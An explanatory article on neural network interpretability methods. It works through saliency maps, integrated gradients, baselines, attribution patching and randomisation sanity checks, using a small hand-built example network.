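# Saliency maps, probing classifiers and causal scrubbing: what each can and cannot establish about a neural network

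## What a neural network computes and what explaining it can mean

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of many small units, each of which does a little arithmetic on some numbers and passes the result on. Such networks classify images, translate text and produce the replies of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Interpretability researchers try to explain why a given network produces its outputs. Their methods include saliency maps, which score each part of an input by how much it mattered to the output; probing classifiers, which test what information a network's internal values carry; and causal scrubbing, which tests a specific claim about how the network works.

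Such methods are needed because of how people build neural networks. A programmer who writes ordinary software chooses its steps. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that the developers of a neural network design only the training process, and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. Anyone with a copy of the network can print every number in it, but it is hard to work out what those numbers are for.

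### Units, layers and training

A network's inputs are numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the products, and then adds another number, the bias. In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2024) give the example of a unit with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and a bias of 0.5. For the inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, its sum is 0.10 + 0.18 + 0.09 + 0.50 = 0.87.

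The unit then applies a fixed nonlinear function to this sum. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). A sum of 0.87 stays 0.87, and a sum of −0.4 becomes 0. The result is the unit's activation on that input. A layer's activation is the list of its units' activations.

Units are arranged in layers. The first layer works on the inputs, and each later layer works on the activations of the one before it. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. Without ReLU or a similar function, the whole stack would collapse into a single layer, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum. Minsky and Papert proved in 1969 that one simple unit cannot compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Jurafsky and Martin show that three ReLU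 units in two layers can compute it. When a ReLU unit's sum is below zero, small enough changes to its inputs leave its activation at exactly zero, which will cause problems for some explanations.

When a network chooses among options, its last layer produces one raw score per option, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Training requires a single number, called the loss, that measures how wrong the output is. The usual loss here is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the right answer. It is about 0.11 if that probability was 0.9, and 2.3 if it was 0.1.

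The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each weight and bias. Each slope is the rate at which the loss would change if only that number rose slightly. Jurafsky and Martin work through a toy case, L = c(a + 2b), with a = 3, b = 1 and c = −2, so that L = −10. The slope of L is −2 with respect to a, −4 with respect to b, and 5 with respect to c. If b rises by 0.01, L falls by 0.04. An algorithm called backpropagation finds all the slopes in one backward sweep from the output, multiplying the slope of each step by the slopes of the steps after it. Training then moves every weight and bias a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process many times. The same algorithm can also find the slope of the output with respect to each input, and many saliency maps start from these slopes.

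### Transformers

Nearly all of today's language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first replaces each token with a long list of numbers, called the token's embedding, and then keeps a running list of numbers for each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this list the residual stream.

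Two kinds of component work on the stream, attention layers and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). An attention layer contains several attention heads that operate in parallel. For each position, a head computes how much weight to give to the other positions, takes a weighted average of numbers derived from the streams there, and adds the result to the stream at that position. Elhage and colleagues describe this as moving information from one token to another. In "The capital of France is", for instance, a head might carry something about "France" to the position of "is", where the model predicts the next token. An MLP is a small network of the type described above, and it works on each position separately.

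Neither kind overwrites the stream. Each adds its output to what is already there, so that at any depth

residual stream = embedding + attention output 1 + MLP output 1 + attention output 2 + MLP output 2 + …

The formula omits layer normalisation, a rescaling step. One more matrix turns the final sum into a logit for every possible next token. Saying that components "read from" and "write to" the stream means only that they take it as input and add to it.

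This running sum makes a transformer easier to analyze in parts, because a researcher can replace one head's term with another value and let the later layers run on the altered sum. But a later head computes its output from the sum so far, so changing an early term usually changes later ones too.

Some newer transformers carry several residual streams side by side. The one described in *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026), which has 1.6 trillion parameters (weights and biases), remixes its streams at each layer in proportions that depend partly on the input. Most interpretability techniques assume a single stream and do not transfer directly to such models (Peng, Rai and colleagues, 2026, *Ablate and Rescue*).

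### Three questions about one output

Suppose a language model receives "The capital of France is" and its top prediction is "Paris". Asking why can mean at least three different things.

One question is *which parts of this input affected the output*. "France" and "capital" may both have mattered, or the model might have produced "Paris" after almost any sentence containing "France". A saliency map addresses this question by giving each token a score.

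Researchers may want to know *what information the activations carry*, for example whether the activations at the position of "France" encode that the country is in Europe. To find out, they train a probe, a separate classifier, to predict the continent from the activations while keeping the network fixed.

Or one may want to know *by what steps the model computes the output*: which components pick out the country, which supply its capital, and in what order. Causal scrubbing tests a proposed answer by swapping activations that should be interchangeable if the proposal is right. It does not discover the steps, so someone has to propose them first.

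The survey *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) names attribution (which includes saliency maps), probing and causal intervention as the three main approaches to studying the inside of a network. Another survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), stresses that attribution can identify which inputs matter for a prediction without showing how the network processes them.

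Most disputes over these methods involve using an answer to one question to support a claim about another. It might be possible to work out from the activations that France is in Europe, even though this fact plays no part in producing "Paris". Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with a good enough instrument could work out from the ripples which word the letters spelled, but nobody would conclude that the pond had used the word. We also can't determine a network's steps from its outputs, since two networks can give identical outputs on every test and compute them in quite different ways.

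### Observing and intervening

A falling barometer is a good sign of a coming storm, but it does not cause the storm. Low air pressure causes both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes the standard way to show this, which is to set the dial by a means unrelated to air pressure, such as a randomising device. The link between dial and storm then disappears. If storms had continued to follow the dial, that would have been evidence that the dial was a cause.

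Intervening on a neural network means setting an activation to a chosen value, rather than only observing it, and letting the rest of the network run. Millière and Buckner illustrate this with prompts about capitals. A researcher runs the model on "The capital of France is" and saves the activations. On "The capital of Germany is", the model answers "Berlin". The researcher then runs the Germany prompt again, but overwrites one component's activation with the value saved from the France prompt. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that component carries information the model uses, in the sense that changing the information would change the output.

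The choice of replacement value matters. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, lists zeros, averages over many inputs, random noise, and values from a run on a different input. It warns that a replacement unlike anything the network normally produces may wreck the output for reasons that have little to do with the component under study. Using a value from another real input reduces this danger, and causal scrubbing uses such replacements.

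In an experiment by Peng and colleagues, observing a network gave a different impression of it than intervening did. They trained a 781-million-parameter language model with four parallel residual streams and measured how similar the activations in the streams were. Streams 1 and 3 looked fairly similar. The researchers then set both to zero, which damaged the model's predictions, and restored one at a time. Restoring stream 3 alone undid about 82% of the damage on average, while restoring stream 1 alone undid about 67%. The similarity of the activations was therefore a poor guide to how much the model depended on each stream.

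Probing alone only observes a network, whereas causal scrubbing intervenes on it. Saliency maps are harder to classify. Barez and colleagues group them with probes, short of the causal end of the spectrum, but *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) contrasts the two on the grounds that gradient attribution generally does measure causal properties. The second classification seems right, within limits. A gradient measures how the output would change if an input changed, but only for very small changes, and a gradient with respect to the input doesn't describe the steps between input and output.

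Barez and colleagues note that showing an intervention changes a behaviour is a much weaker result than identifying the mechanism behind it. A mechanic who pulls out a cable and stops the engine has learned that the cable matters, but may still not know how the engine works.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is *faithful* if it matches how the model actually produces its output, and *plausible* if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, criticize researchers for often conflating the two and give an example of how this could do harm. A judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation, because it encourages unwarranted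 trust.

Researchers can easily test an explanation's plausibility by asking people. Testing its faithfulness is much harder because there is no independent record of the model's reasoning to compare the explanation with. Researchers therefore use indirect tests, and they disagree about which ones are good.

### The example network

It helps to have one network for which there is no doubt about the right answer. The example network has three inputs, x1, x2 and x3, each of which is either 0 or 1. It has two hidden units and one output:

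h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.5)

h2 = x3

y = 2·h1 + 0·h2

The network's weights are hand-picked, like those of the textbook network for "exclusive or". The second hidden unit copies x3. Making it a ReLU unit too would change nothing, since x3 is never negative. The table lists all eight possible cases for the three inputs.

| x1 | x2 | x3 | x1 + x2 − 1.5 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
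| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The output is 1 only when x1 and x2 are both 1, so the network computes the logical function "x1 and x2". Unless both inputs are 1, the sum in h1 is not above zero, so ReLU sets h1 to 0. When both are 1, h1 is 0.5, which the output weight doubles to 1.

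In every row, h2 holds the exact value of the third input, x3, but the network then multiplies h2 by zero, so x3 has no effect on the output.

Large networks are seldom this simple. Individual units often respond to several unrelated things, and there are too many possible inputs to list in a table. A method that handles the example network correctly may therefore still fail on a language model. But if a method gives a misleading answer about the example network, the cause cannot be the network's size or uncertainty about what it computes.

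## How gradients turn a prediction into a saliency map

When the example network's input is x1 = 1, x2 = 1 and x3 = 0, the sum inside h1 is 0.5. The ReLU passes this positive value unchanged, so y = 2(x1 + x2 − 1.5). Raising either x1 or x2 by 0.01 raises y by 0.02, while changing x3 has no effect. The gradient, which lists the slope of y with respect to each input, is therefore (2, 2, 0). This is a simple saliency map.

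### The plain gradient

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, made such maps for an image classifier trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They started from a linear model, where the score of a class is a weighted sum of pixel values and the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but very close to a given image I₀ a linear function approximates it:

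S(I) ≈ w·I + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

A pixel's saliency is the absolute value of the slope of the class score S with respect to that pixel. In a colour image, each pixel has a red, a green and a blue slope, and its saliency is the largest of their absolute values. A high value means that a small change to the pixel would change the score a lot. Computing the whole map takes one backward pass, regardless of the number of pixels.

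Simonyan and colleagues expected these pixels to lie on the object, so they used the maps to enter a 2013 contest for locating objects in photographs. They used a standard tool to extend the regions marked by the maps to neighbouring pixels of similar colour. Their error rate was 46.4%, a good result for a network that had seen only class labels. The winner, which had learned from marked object locations, had an error rate of 29.9%. The result shows that the maps help to find the object, but it doesn't show why the network named it, since a classifier might recognise a boat partly by the water.

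### Clearer pictures

Plain gradient maps look noisy, with bright pixels scattered over the image. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, allowed that those pixels might really be central to the decision, but they suspected that the slopes fluctuate for no interesting reason. They altered a photograph by an amount too small to see and tracked the slopes for one pixel along the way. The network classified every version correctly, yet the slopes changed a great deal. Their remedy is to average the maps of n noisy copies of the image:

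SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × [M(x + ε₁) + … + M(x + εₙ)]

M is the plain gradient map and each ε is random noise. Noise of 10–20% of the range of pixel values worked well, and using more than 50 copies made little visible difference, so a map takes roughly 50 backward passes. Smilkov and colleagues judged the results by eye, since they had no correct maps to compare them with. Their evidence is therefore more about whether the maps are plausible than whether they are faithful.

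Guided backpropagation, from Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, alters the backward pass itself. Ordinary backpropagation sends a slope back through a ReLU unit only if the unit's sum z was above zero on this input. Guided backpropagation also requires the arriving slope to be positive:

signal passed back = signal received × [z > 0] × [signal received > 0]

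Each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. The method is meant to leave out units that push the output down. It takes one backward pass and gives sharp pictures, but as Springenberg and colleagues say, the result is no longer a true gradient. Suppose the example network's output were −2·h1. At (1, 1, 0) the gradient would be (−2, −2, 0), but guided backpropagation would return (0, 0, 0), even though the first two inputs determine the output. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, later found that guided backpropagation's maps hardly change when random numbers replace a network's trained weights.

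Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, had a different complaint. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, guided backpropagation gave nearly identical maps for the two animals. Their own method, Grad-CAM, is for convolutional networks, which scan an image for many small patterns. Each pattern detector produces a grid of activations, A_k, showing where in the image it responded. Grad-CAM takes the grids of the last convolutional layer, gives each one a weight, and adds them up:

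α_k = average of ∂y/∂A_k over all positions in grid k

map = ReLU(α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + …)

In these formulas, y is the score of the chosen class. The final ReLU keeps only the positions that count in favour of that class. Without it, the maps sometimes also highlighted other things. Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass, and it separates the cat from the dog. But its maps have low resolution, only 14 × 14 for the networks Selvaraju and colleagues used.

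### From slopes to contributions

The slope of a model's output with respect to an input can differ from how much that input contributed to the output. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with two investments whose total value in ten years is C = 1.05·x1 + 10·x2. The slopes are 1.05 and 10, so an investor with one more dollar should put it into x2. But if the investor had already put $100,000 into x1 and $1,000 into x2, x1 would account for $105,000 of the final capital and x2 for only $10,000.

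Multiplying each slope by the input gives contributions of this kind:

score of input i = x_i × ∂y/∂x_i

*Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar et al., 2016) describes gradient times input as an estimate of how much the output would change if the input went to zero. It takes hardly any more computation than the plain gradient, and for a linear model without a bias, the scores for the input features add up exactly to the output.

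In the example network, the scores do not sum to the output. At (1, 1, 0) the scores are (2, 2, 0), which sum to 4, but the output is 1. While x1 + x2 is above 1.5, the output is y = 2·x1 + 2·x2 − 3. The slope of 2 holds only in this region, but the method extends it down to zero, so the scores leave out the −3.

The method can also give a low score to an input that matters, because of *saturation*. An output saturates when further changes in an input no longer affect it. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the gradient and gradient times input both give x a score of zero, even though x is the only input.

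Shrikumar and colleagues trained a network to recognise DNA sequences that contain both of two patterns, GATA and CAGATG. On a sequence containing both, gradient times input failed to credit GATA, even though it was an important input. Their own method, DeepLIFT, found both patterns. It compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues dealt with saturation by averaging slopes over a range of inputs. Their method, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline x′ that is meant to represent the absence of any signal, and moves in a straight line to the real input x:

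IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

F is the network's output, and the integral is the average slope along the line. For the earlier function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives x a score of 1, which correctly matches the change in output from the baseline to the input.

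In practice, a computer approximates the result by adding up slopes at evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring it within 5% of the exact value, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system. The method therefore takes tens or hundreds of times as much computation as a plain gradient.

For the example network at (1, 1, 0) with baseline (0, 0, 0), the line runs through the points (α, α, 0). The sum x1 + x2 = 2α exceeds 1.5 only when α exceeds 0.75. The slopes are therefore 0 for the first three quarters of the line and 2 for the last quarter, so they average 0.5. The attributions are (0.5, 0.5, 0), and this time they sum to 1.

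That is no accident. Integrated gradients always satisfies *completeness*:

sum of the attributions = F(x) − F(x′)

Over any tiny step along the line, the change in the output is the sum of each input's slope times its movement. Adding up all the steps gives the total change. Sundararajan and colleagues consider completeness clearly desirable when people use the model's score as a number, for example to set insurance premiums. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) adds that completeness lets us read each attribution as a portion of the change, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) argues that it gives the size and sign of an attribution their meaning. An attribution of 0.5 is half of a change of 1, whereas it is hard to say what the 2s from gradient times input are parts of.

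Another property is *linearity*. If a network computes a·f₁ + b·f₂, its attributions should be a times those for f₁ plus b times those for f₂. Sundararajan and colleagues want attributions to preserve any linear structure in the network, and *A Rigorous Study* mentions models that combine weighted votes from several other models. The example network is a weighted sum, y = 2·h1 + 0·h2. At (1, 1, 1), from the zero baseline, the attributions for h1 are (0.25, 0.25, 0) and those for h2 are (0, 0, 1). Doubling the first list and multiplying the second by zero gives (0.5, 0.5, 0). The third input correctly gets no credit, even though h2 copies it perfectly.

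These properties nearly single out integrated gradients. Suppose we also require that an input with no effect scores zero, and that two networks computing the same function get the same attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues cite a theorem from the economics of cost sharing that then leaves only methods that add up slopes along some path from the baseline to the input, or that average over several paths. The attributions depend on the path. If x1 goes from 0 to 1 before x2 starts to move, the example network's output rises only during the second stage, so x2 gets all the credit. The straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike.

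Averaging over paths also treats the inputs alike, but it can give different answers from integrated gradients. For example, when the function is min(x1, x2), the input is (1, 3) and the baseline is zero, integrated gradients gives x1 all the credit. Averaging over the two orders in which x1 and x2 could change gives each of them half. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one result over the other is "somewhat subjective".

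### The choice of baseline

If the input to the example network is still (1, 1, 0) but the baseline is (1, 0, 0), the line between them consists of the points (1, α, 0). The slopes are 0 until α passes 0.5 and 2 after that, so their average is 1. The second input changes by 1, so its attribution is 1. The first input does not change, so the formula multiplies its average slope by zero. The attributions are (0, 1, 0).

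Both (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 1, 0) satisfy completeness, which requires only that the attributions sum to the change in output. That change is 1 in both cases, because the output is 0 at either baseline and 1 at the input. The even split describes x1 and x2 going from 0 to 1 together, while the other result describes x2 going from 0 to 1 with x1 already at 1. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) get the same two results for x1·x2 and regard both as valid because they rest on different comparisons. I think that is right, so "x1 got no credit" does not mean "x1 did not matter", since the output would have been 0 with x1 at 0.

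Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline that gives an output near zero and conveys a complete absence of signal, such as a black image. The example network's output is zero at both baselines, so the first condition does not help choose between them. The second depends on what the inputs stand for. If 0 means "absent", (0, 0, 0) is the natural choice. In an image, however, a black pixel may be part of a black ball, and with a black baseline that pixel can never receive any credit. Smilkov and colleagues raise the same problem for gradient times input.

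### Sensitivity, shares and the effect of a change

At (1, 0, 0), the example network's gradient is (0, 0, 0), because the sum inside h1 is −0.5 and the ReLU is off. Integrated gradients from the zero baseline also gives (0, 0, 0), because the ReLU stays off along the whole line. This attribution is complete, since the output is 0 at both ends, yet changing x2 from 0 to 1 would change the output from 0 to 1.

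| | At (1, 1, 0) | At (1, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (2, 2, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Change in y from flipping each input alone | (−1, −1, 0) | (0, +1, 0) |

These numbers are all correct, but they measure different things. The gradient measures *local sensitivity*, the response to a very small change, and at (1, 0, 0) no very small change has any effect. Integrated gradients measures each input's *share* of the difference between this output and the baseline's, which is zero here. Only the last row, which gives the *effect of a finite change*, shows whether a different x2 would have led to a different output. The other two rows give x2 and x3 the same score of zero at (1, 0, 0), although flipping x2 would change the output and x3 can never affect it.

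SmoothGrad helps only a little. With noise of 20%, about one noisy copy in 26 crosses the threshold, and the average map is about (0.08, 0.08, 0). This map distinguishes x2 from x3, but it gives x1 the same score as x2, even though flipping x1 here has no effect. With noise of 10%, only about one copy in 5,000 crosses the threshold, so a map from 50 copies would almost certainly be all zeros.

No formula could capture all the finite changes with one score per input. At (1, 1, 0), setting x1, x2 or both to zero lowers the output by 1. To match all three effects, the scores for x1 and x2 would each have to be 1 and also sum to 1, which is impossible. Ancona and colleagues proved that scores from the methods they compared, including gradient times input and integrated gradients, can add up to the right effect for every set of inputs only if the model behaves linearly.

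### Gradients in language models

With a language model, the inputs are token embeddings. For "The capital of France is", the output could be the logit of "Paris", and backpropagation gives a slope for every number in every token's embedding. Researchers then have to combine each token's slopes into one score. *ABLE* (2026) uses gradient times input, partly because the method takes only one forward and one backward pass. It multiplies each number in a token's embedding by its slope and adds up the products.

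Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, instead take the length of the list of slopes, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. It measures the most that a tiny change of fixed size to the embedding could move the output. In a small LLaMA model, this traced the prediction that a person was "liberal" to the word "Columbia", and the prediction "conservative" to "the South". Another version of their method measures effects on the whole distribution of next-token probabilities, which suits translation, where several next words may be equally good. Both versions still measure local sensitivity, meaning the effect of changes too small to turn "Columbia" into another word.

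Integrated gradients needs a baseline, and text has no obvious counterpart to a black image. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) lists four candidates (zeros, a mask token, a padding token and the average embedding) and warns that the choice affects how reliable the attributions are. Sundararajan and colleagues recommended zeros. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (2026) uses padding as the baseline when scoring the parts of a model's written reasoning.

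*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) objects that ordinary language models, which generate text one token at a time, never learned to treat zeros or padding as missing information. The model in that work was trained to fill in masked tokens, so its mask token does represent missing information. This seems a real advantage, but only models trained this way have it. Integrated gradients can still be useful for other models, since *GrAInS* (2025) found the method more reliable than plain gradients or SmoothGrad on both language and vision-language models.

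Memory use is also a problem. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) used 16 points per line to save memory, fewer than the 20 to 300 that Sundararajan and colleagues found sufficient. It is easy to check whether 16 points are enough by seeing if the attributions add up to the change in the output.

Long answers add another difficulty, because each token a model generates becomes part of the input for the next. In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, Walker and Ewetz (2025) point out that attributing a late token directly to the prompt misses any influence that passed through earlier parts of the answer. Tracing this indirect influence as well improved their scores on faithfulness tests by up to 40% on average.

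Researchers also apply gradients to activations inside the model. Measuring a component's effect by intervention, i.e. by overwriting its activation a with the value a′ from another prompt, takes a separate run for every component. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects from one backward pass:

estimated effect = (a′ − a) × ∂y/∂a

This is gradient times input with a different activation in place of zero, and it has the same weaknesses. Suppose the component is the sum inside h1, which is −0.5 at (1, 0, 0) and 0.5 at (1, 1, 0). Replacing −0.5 with 0.5 raises the output by 1, but the slope at −0.5 is zero, so the estimated change is zero. Replacing 0.5 with −0.5 lowers the output by 1, but the estimated drop is 2.

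One remedy is to average the slopes over inputs between the two prompts, as in integrated gradients. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) and *Beyond Patching* (2026) describe this as a way to deal with slopes near zero. *RelP* (2025) replaces the slopes with coefficients from a different backward rule. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) estimate that integrated gradients takes about 25 GPU-days per task on models with 8 billion parameters or more. They find that most of the error comes from nonlinear steps after the component, and they correct for it by also measuring how fast the slope is changing. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, applying this correction at five points between the two activations cut the error by up to 82%.

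A single such correction would not help with the example network, because a ReLU's slope is constant on each side of its threshold and so doesn't indicate where the jump is. Zhang and Wang's analysis assumes smooth activation functions, which many language models use instead of ReLU.

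## Whether a saliency map depends on what the model learned

A saliency method will produce a map for any network, even one whose weights are random numbers. If a method gives much the same map for a trained network as for a random one, the map cannot explain what the trained network learned, because the random network has learned nothing. Adebayo and colleagues tested this on, among other networks, one that estimates children's ages from X-rays of their bones. They made a map for one X-ray with guided backpropagation, then replaced all of the network's weights with random numbers and made a second map, which looks the same as the first.

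### Random weights

In their first test, Adebayo and colleagues computed a saliency map for a trained network, replaced the weights in the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and computed the map again for the same image. They then randomised the next layer down as well, and continued until they had randomised every layer, recomputing the map each time. In another version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact, to see which layers the map depended on.

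They ran this test on Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, which they randomised in 17 steps. They also tested small networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes). They compared maps using rank correlation, which is 1 if both maps put the pixels in the same order of importance and 0 if the orders are unrelated. They computed it with both signed scores and absolute values. For photographs they added two measures of visual similarity, including the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the maps patch by patch.

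Randomising the weights changed plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps, but hardly changed guided backpropagation maps, even when every layer was random. Guided Grad-CAM maps, which multiply a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, also hardly changed. For integrated gradients and gradient times input, a bird in a photograph remained visible in the maps after several steps of randomisation, but the signed rank correlation with the original maps dropped to zero almost at once. The signs, which show whether each pixel counted for or against the class, had become random.

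To see how this can happen in the example network, suppose we replace its output weights, 2 and 0, with the random numbers −0.8 and 1.2, so that y = −0.8·h1 + 1.2·h2.

| Map at (1, 1, 0) | Original network | Random output weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (2, 2, 0) | (−0.8, −0.8, 1.2) |
| Gradient times input | (2, 2, 0) | (−0.8, −0.8, 0) |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (−0.2, −0.2, 0) |

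In the new network, x3 now affects the output, and x1 and x2 together lower it. The gradient reflects both changes. The other two methods don't reflect the first, because x3 is zero here and so gets a score of zero whatever the weights are. They reflect the second only in their minus signs. Plotting the absolute values of these scores therefore gives two equally bright inputs and a dark one for both networks.

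In *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) made this objection to an earlier version of the work, which had ignored the signs. Nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black, and with a black baseline those pixels score zero for every network. These shared zeros alone push the rank correlation of absolute values close to 1. When Sundararajan and Taly counted only the other pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4 as soon as the output layer was random. They got about the same correlation by multiplying one image by two sets of pure noise. When they kept the signs and counted all pixels, the correlation fell to 0. Integrated gradients therefore depends on the weights, but a common way of displaying its maps hides this.

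The problem also seems to occur mainly with images. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) computed integrated gradients for Inception without the final multiplication by the input's distance from the baseline. By SSIM, these maps were only about half as similar before and after randomisation as maps that included the multiplication. They then tested BERT, a language model, on classifying sentences as positive or negative. Its token scores changed a great deal under randomisation, with or without the multiplication. Embeddings have no visible outline to carry over into the map, and the positive and negative scores within each token's embedding tend to cancel when summed.

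### Shuffled labels

For their second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7. They trained a new network until it predicted more than 95% of these shuffled labels correctly. It could do this only by memorising them, and it did no better than guessing on new images. They then compared its saliency maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. They reasoned that if an explanation of a diagnosis from a CT scan stayed the same when the diagnoses were assigned at random, it could not explain how scans relate to diagnoses.

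Adebayo and colleagues ran this test only on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation maps changed somewhat but still had positive scores over most of the digit. The digit was still clearly visible in maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input, and the researchers thought an analyst might well mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation.

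This test is harder to interpret than the first. A reviewer of the paper by Adebayo and colleagues pointed out that the same features could help a network both classify an image and memorise it. In that case similar maps would be correct. A network with random weights hasn't learned to do either, so this objection doesn't apply to the first test.

### The comparison with edge detectors

An edge detector is a simple program that marks where an image's brightness changes sharply, without using a neural network or any training. Adebayo and colleagues found that its output closely resembles some saliency maps, and that the most similar maps, those from guided backpropagation and its variants, also changed least in their tests. Someone who sees a bird's outline highlighted in a saliency map may conclude that the network recognised the bird by its shape, even though the map may only show edges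 in the photograph.

They also showed how edges can appear in a map without any learning. Their toy network slides one filter, a 3 × 3 grid of weights, over a grey image, applies ReLU at each position, and adds up the results. A pixel affects only the nine positions where the grid covers it. Its slope is the sum of the weights applied to it at those positions where the ReLU is on. In an even patch of sky, the ReLUs around every pixel are on at the same positions, so all the pixels get the same slope. At an edge, the pattern changes and so does the slope, even if the filter's weights are random.

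One of the same paper's reviewers objected that a network with a single convolutional layer really is little more than an edge detector, so a map that shows edges may describe it correctly. This seems a fair point about the toy network, but it does little to defend guided backpropagation. Inception v3 does much more than detect edges, and its guided backpropagation maps still hardly changed when it lost everything it had learned.

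### Was the task to blame?

An MNIST image contains only a digit. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a random network may therefore respond mainly to the digit, as a trained network does because the digit determines the correct label. A good method would then give similar maps for both networks. The same is true to a lesser degree of ImageNet, where most photographs show one centred object.

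They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of the image. In one, each image joined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. They trained a network to about 77% accuracy on these pairs. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted the whole image for an untrained network, but only the espresso for the trained one. Tasks with digits and added shapes gave similar results.

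Yona and Greenfeld mostly show example maps, but a few clear examples are enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the weights. The method is still not a safe choice for ordinary photographs, because a user could not tell a trained network's map from a random network's. Yona and Greenfeld also conclude that if both methods pass on a suitable task, the test may be too weak to help anyone choose between them.

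### Noise and surviving features

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two faults in the procedure. The first is that noisy maps score well. Two unrelated noise patterns have an SSIM of about zero, so a method that ignored the network and returned fresh noise each time would get a nearly perfect score. Gradient maps of ReLU networks look a lot like noise, which may partly explain their good results.

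The other fault is that randomising from the top leaves much of the network working. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no choice of weights above them can make the output depend on it, so a faithful map should leave the grass dark before and after randomisation. Large activations in the lower layers also tend to keep dominating. Suppose two groups contain the same number of activations, but those in one group are at least ten times as large. By a formula that Binder and colleagues derive, the group with smaller activations has only about a 3% chance of outweighing a positive contribution from the other group to a unit with random weights. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers in such a network, its outputs stayed strongly correlated with the original outputs, so its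 maps should have stayed similar too.

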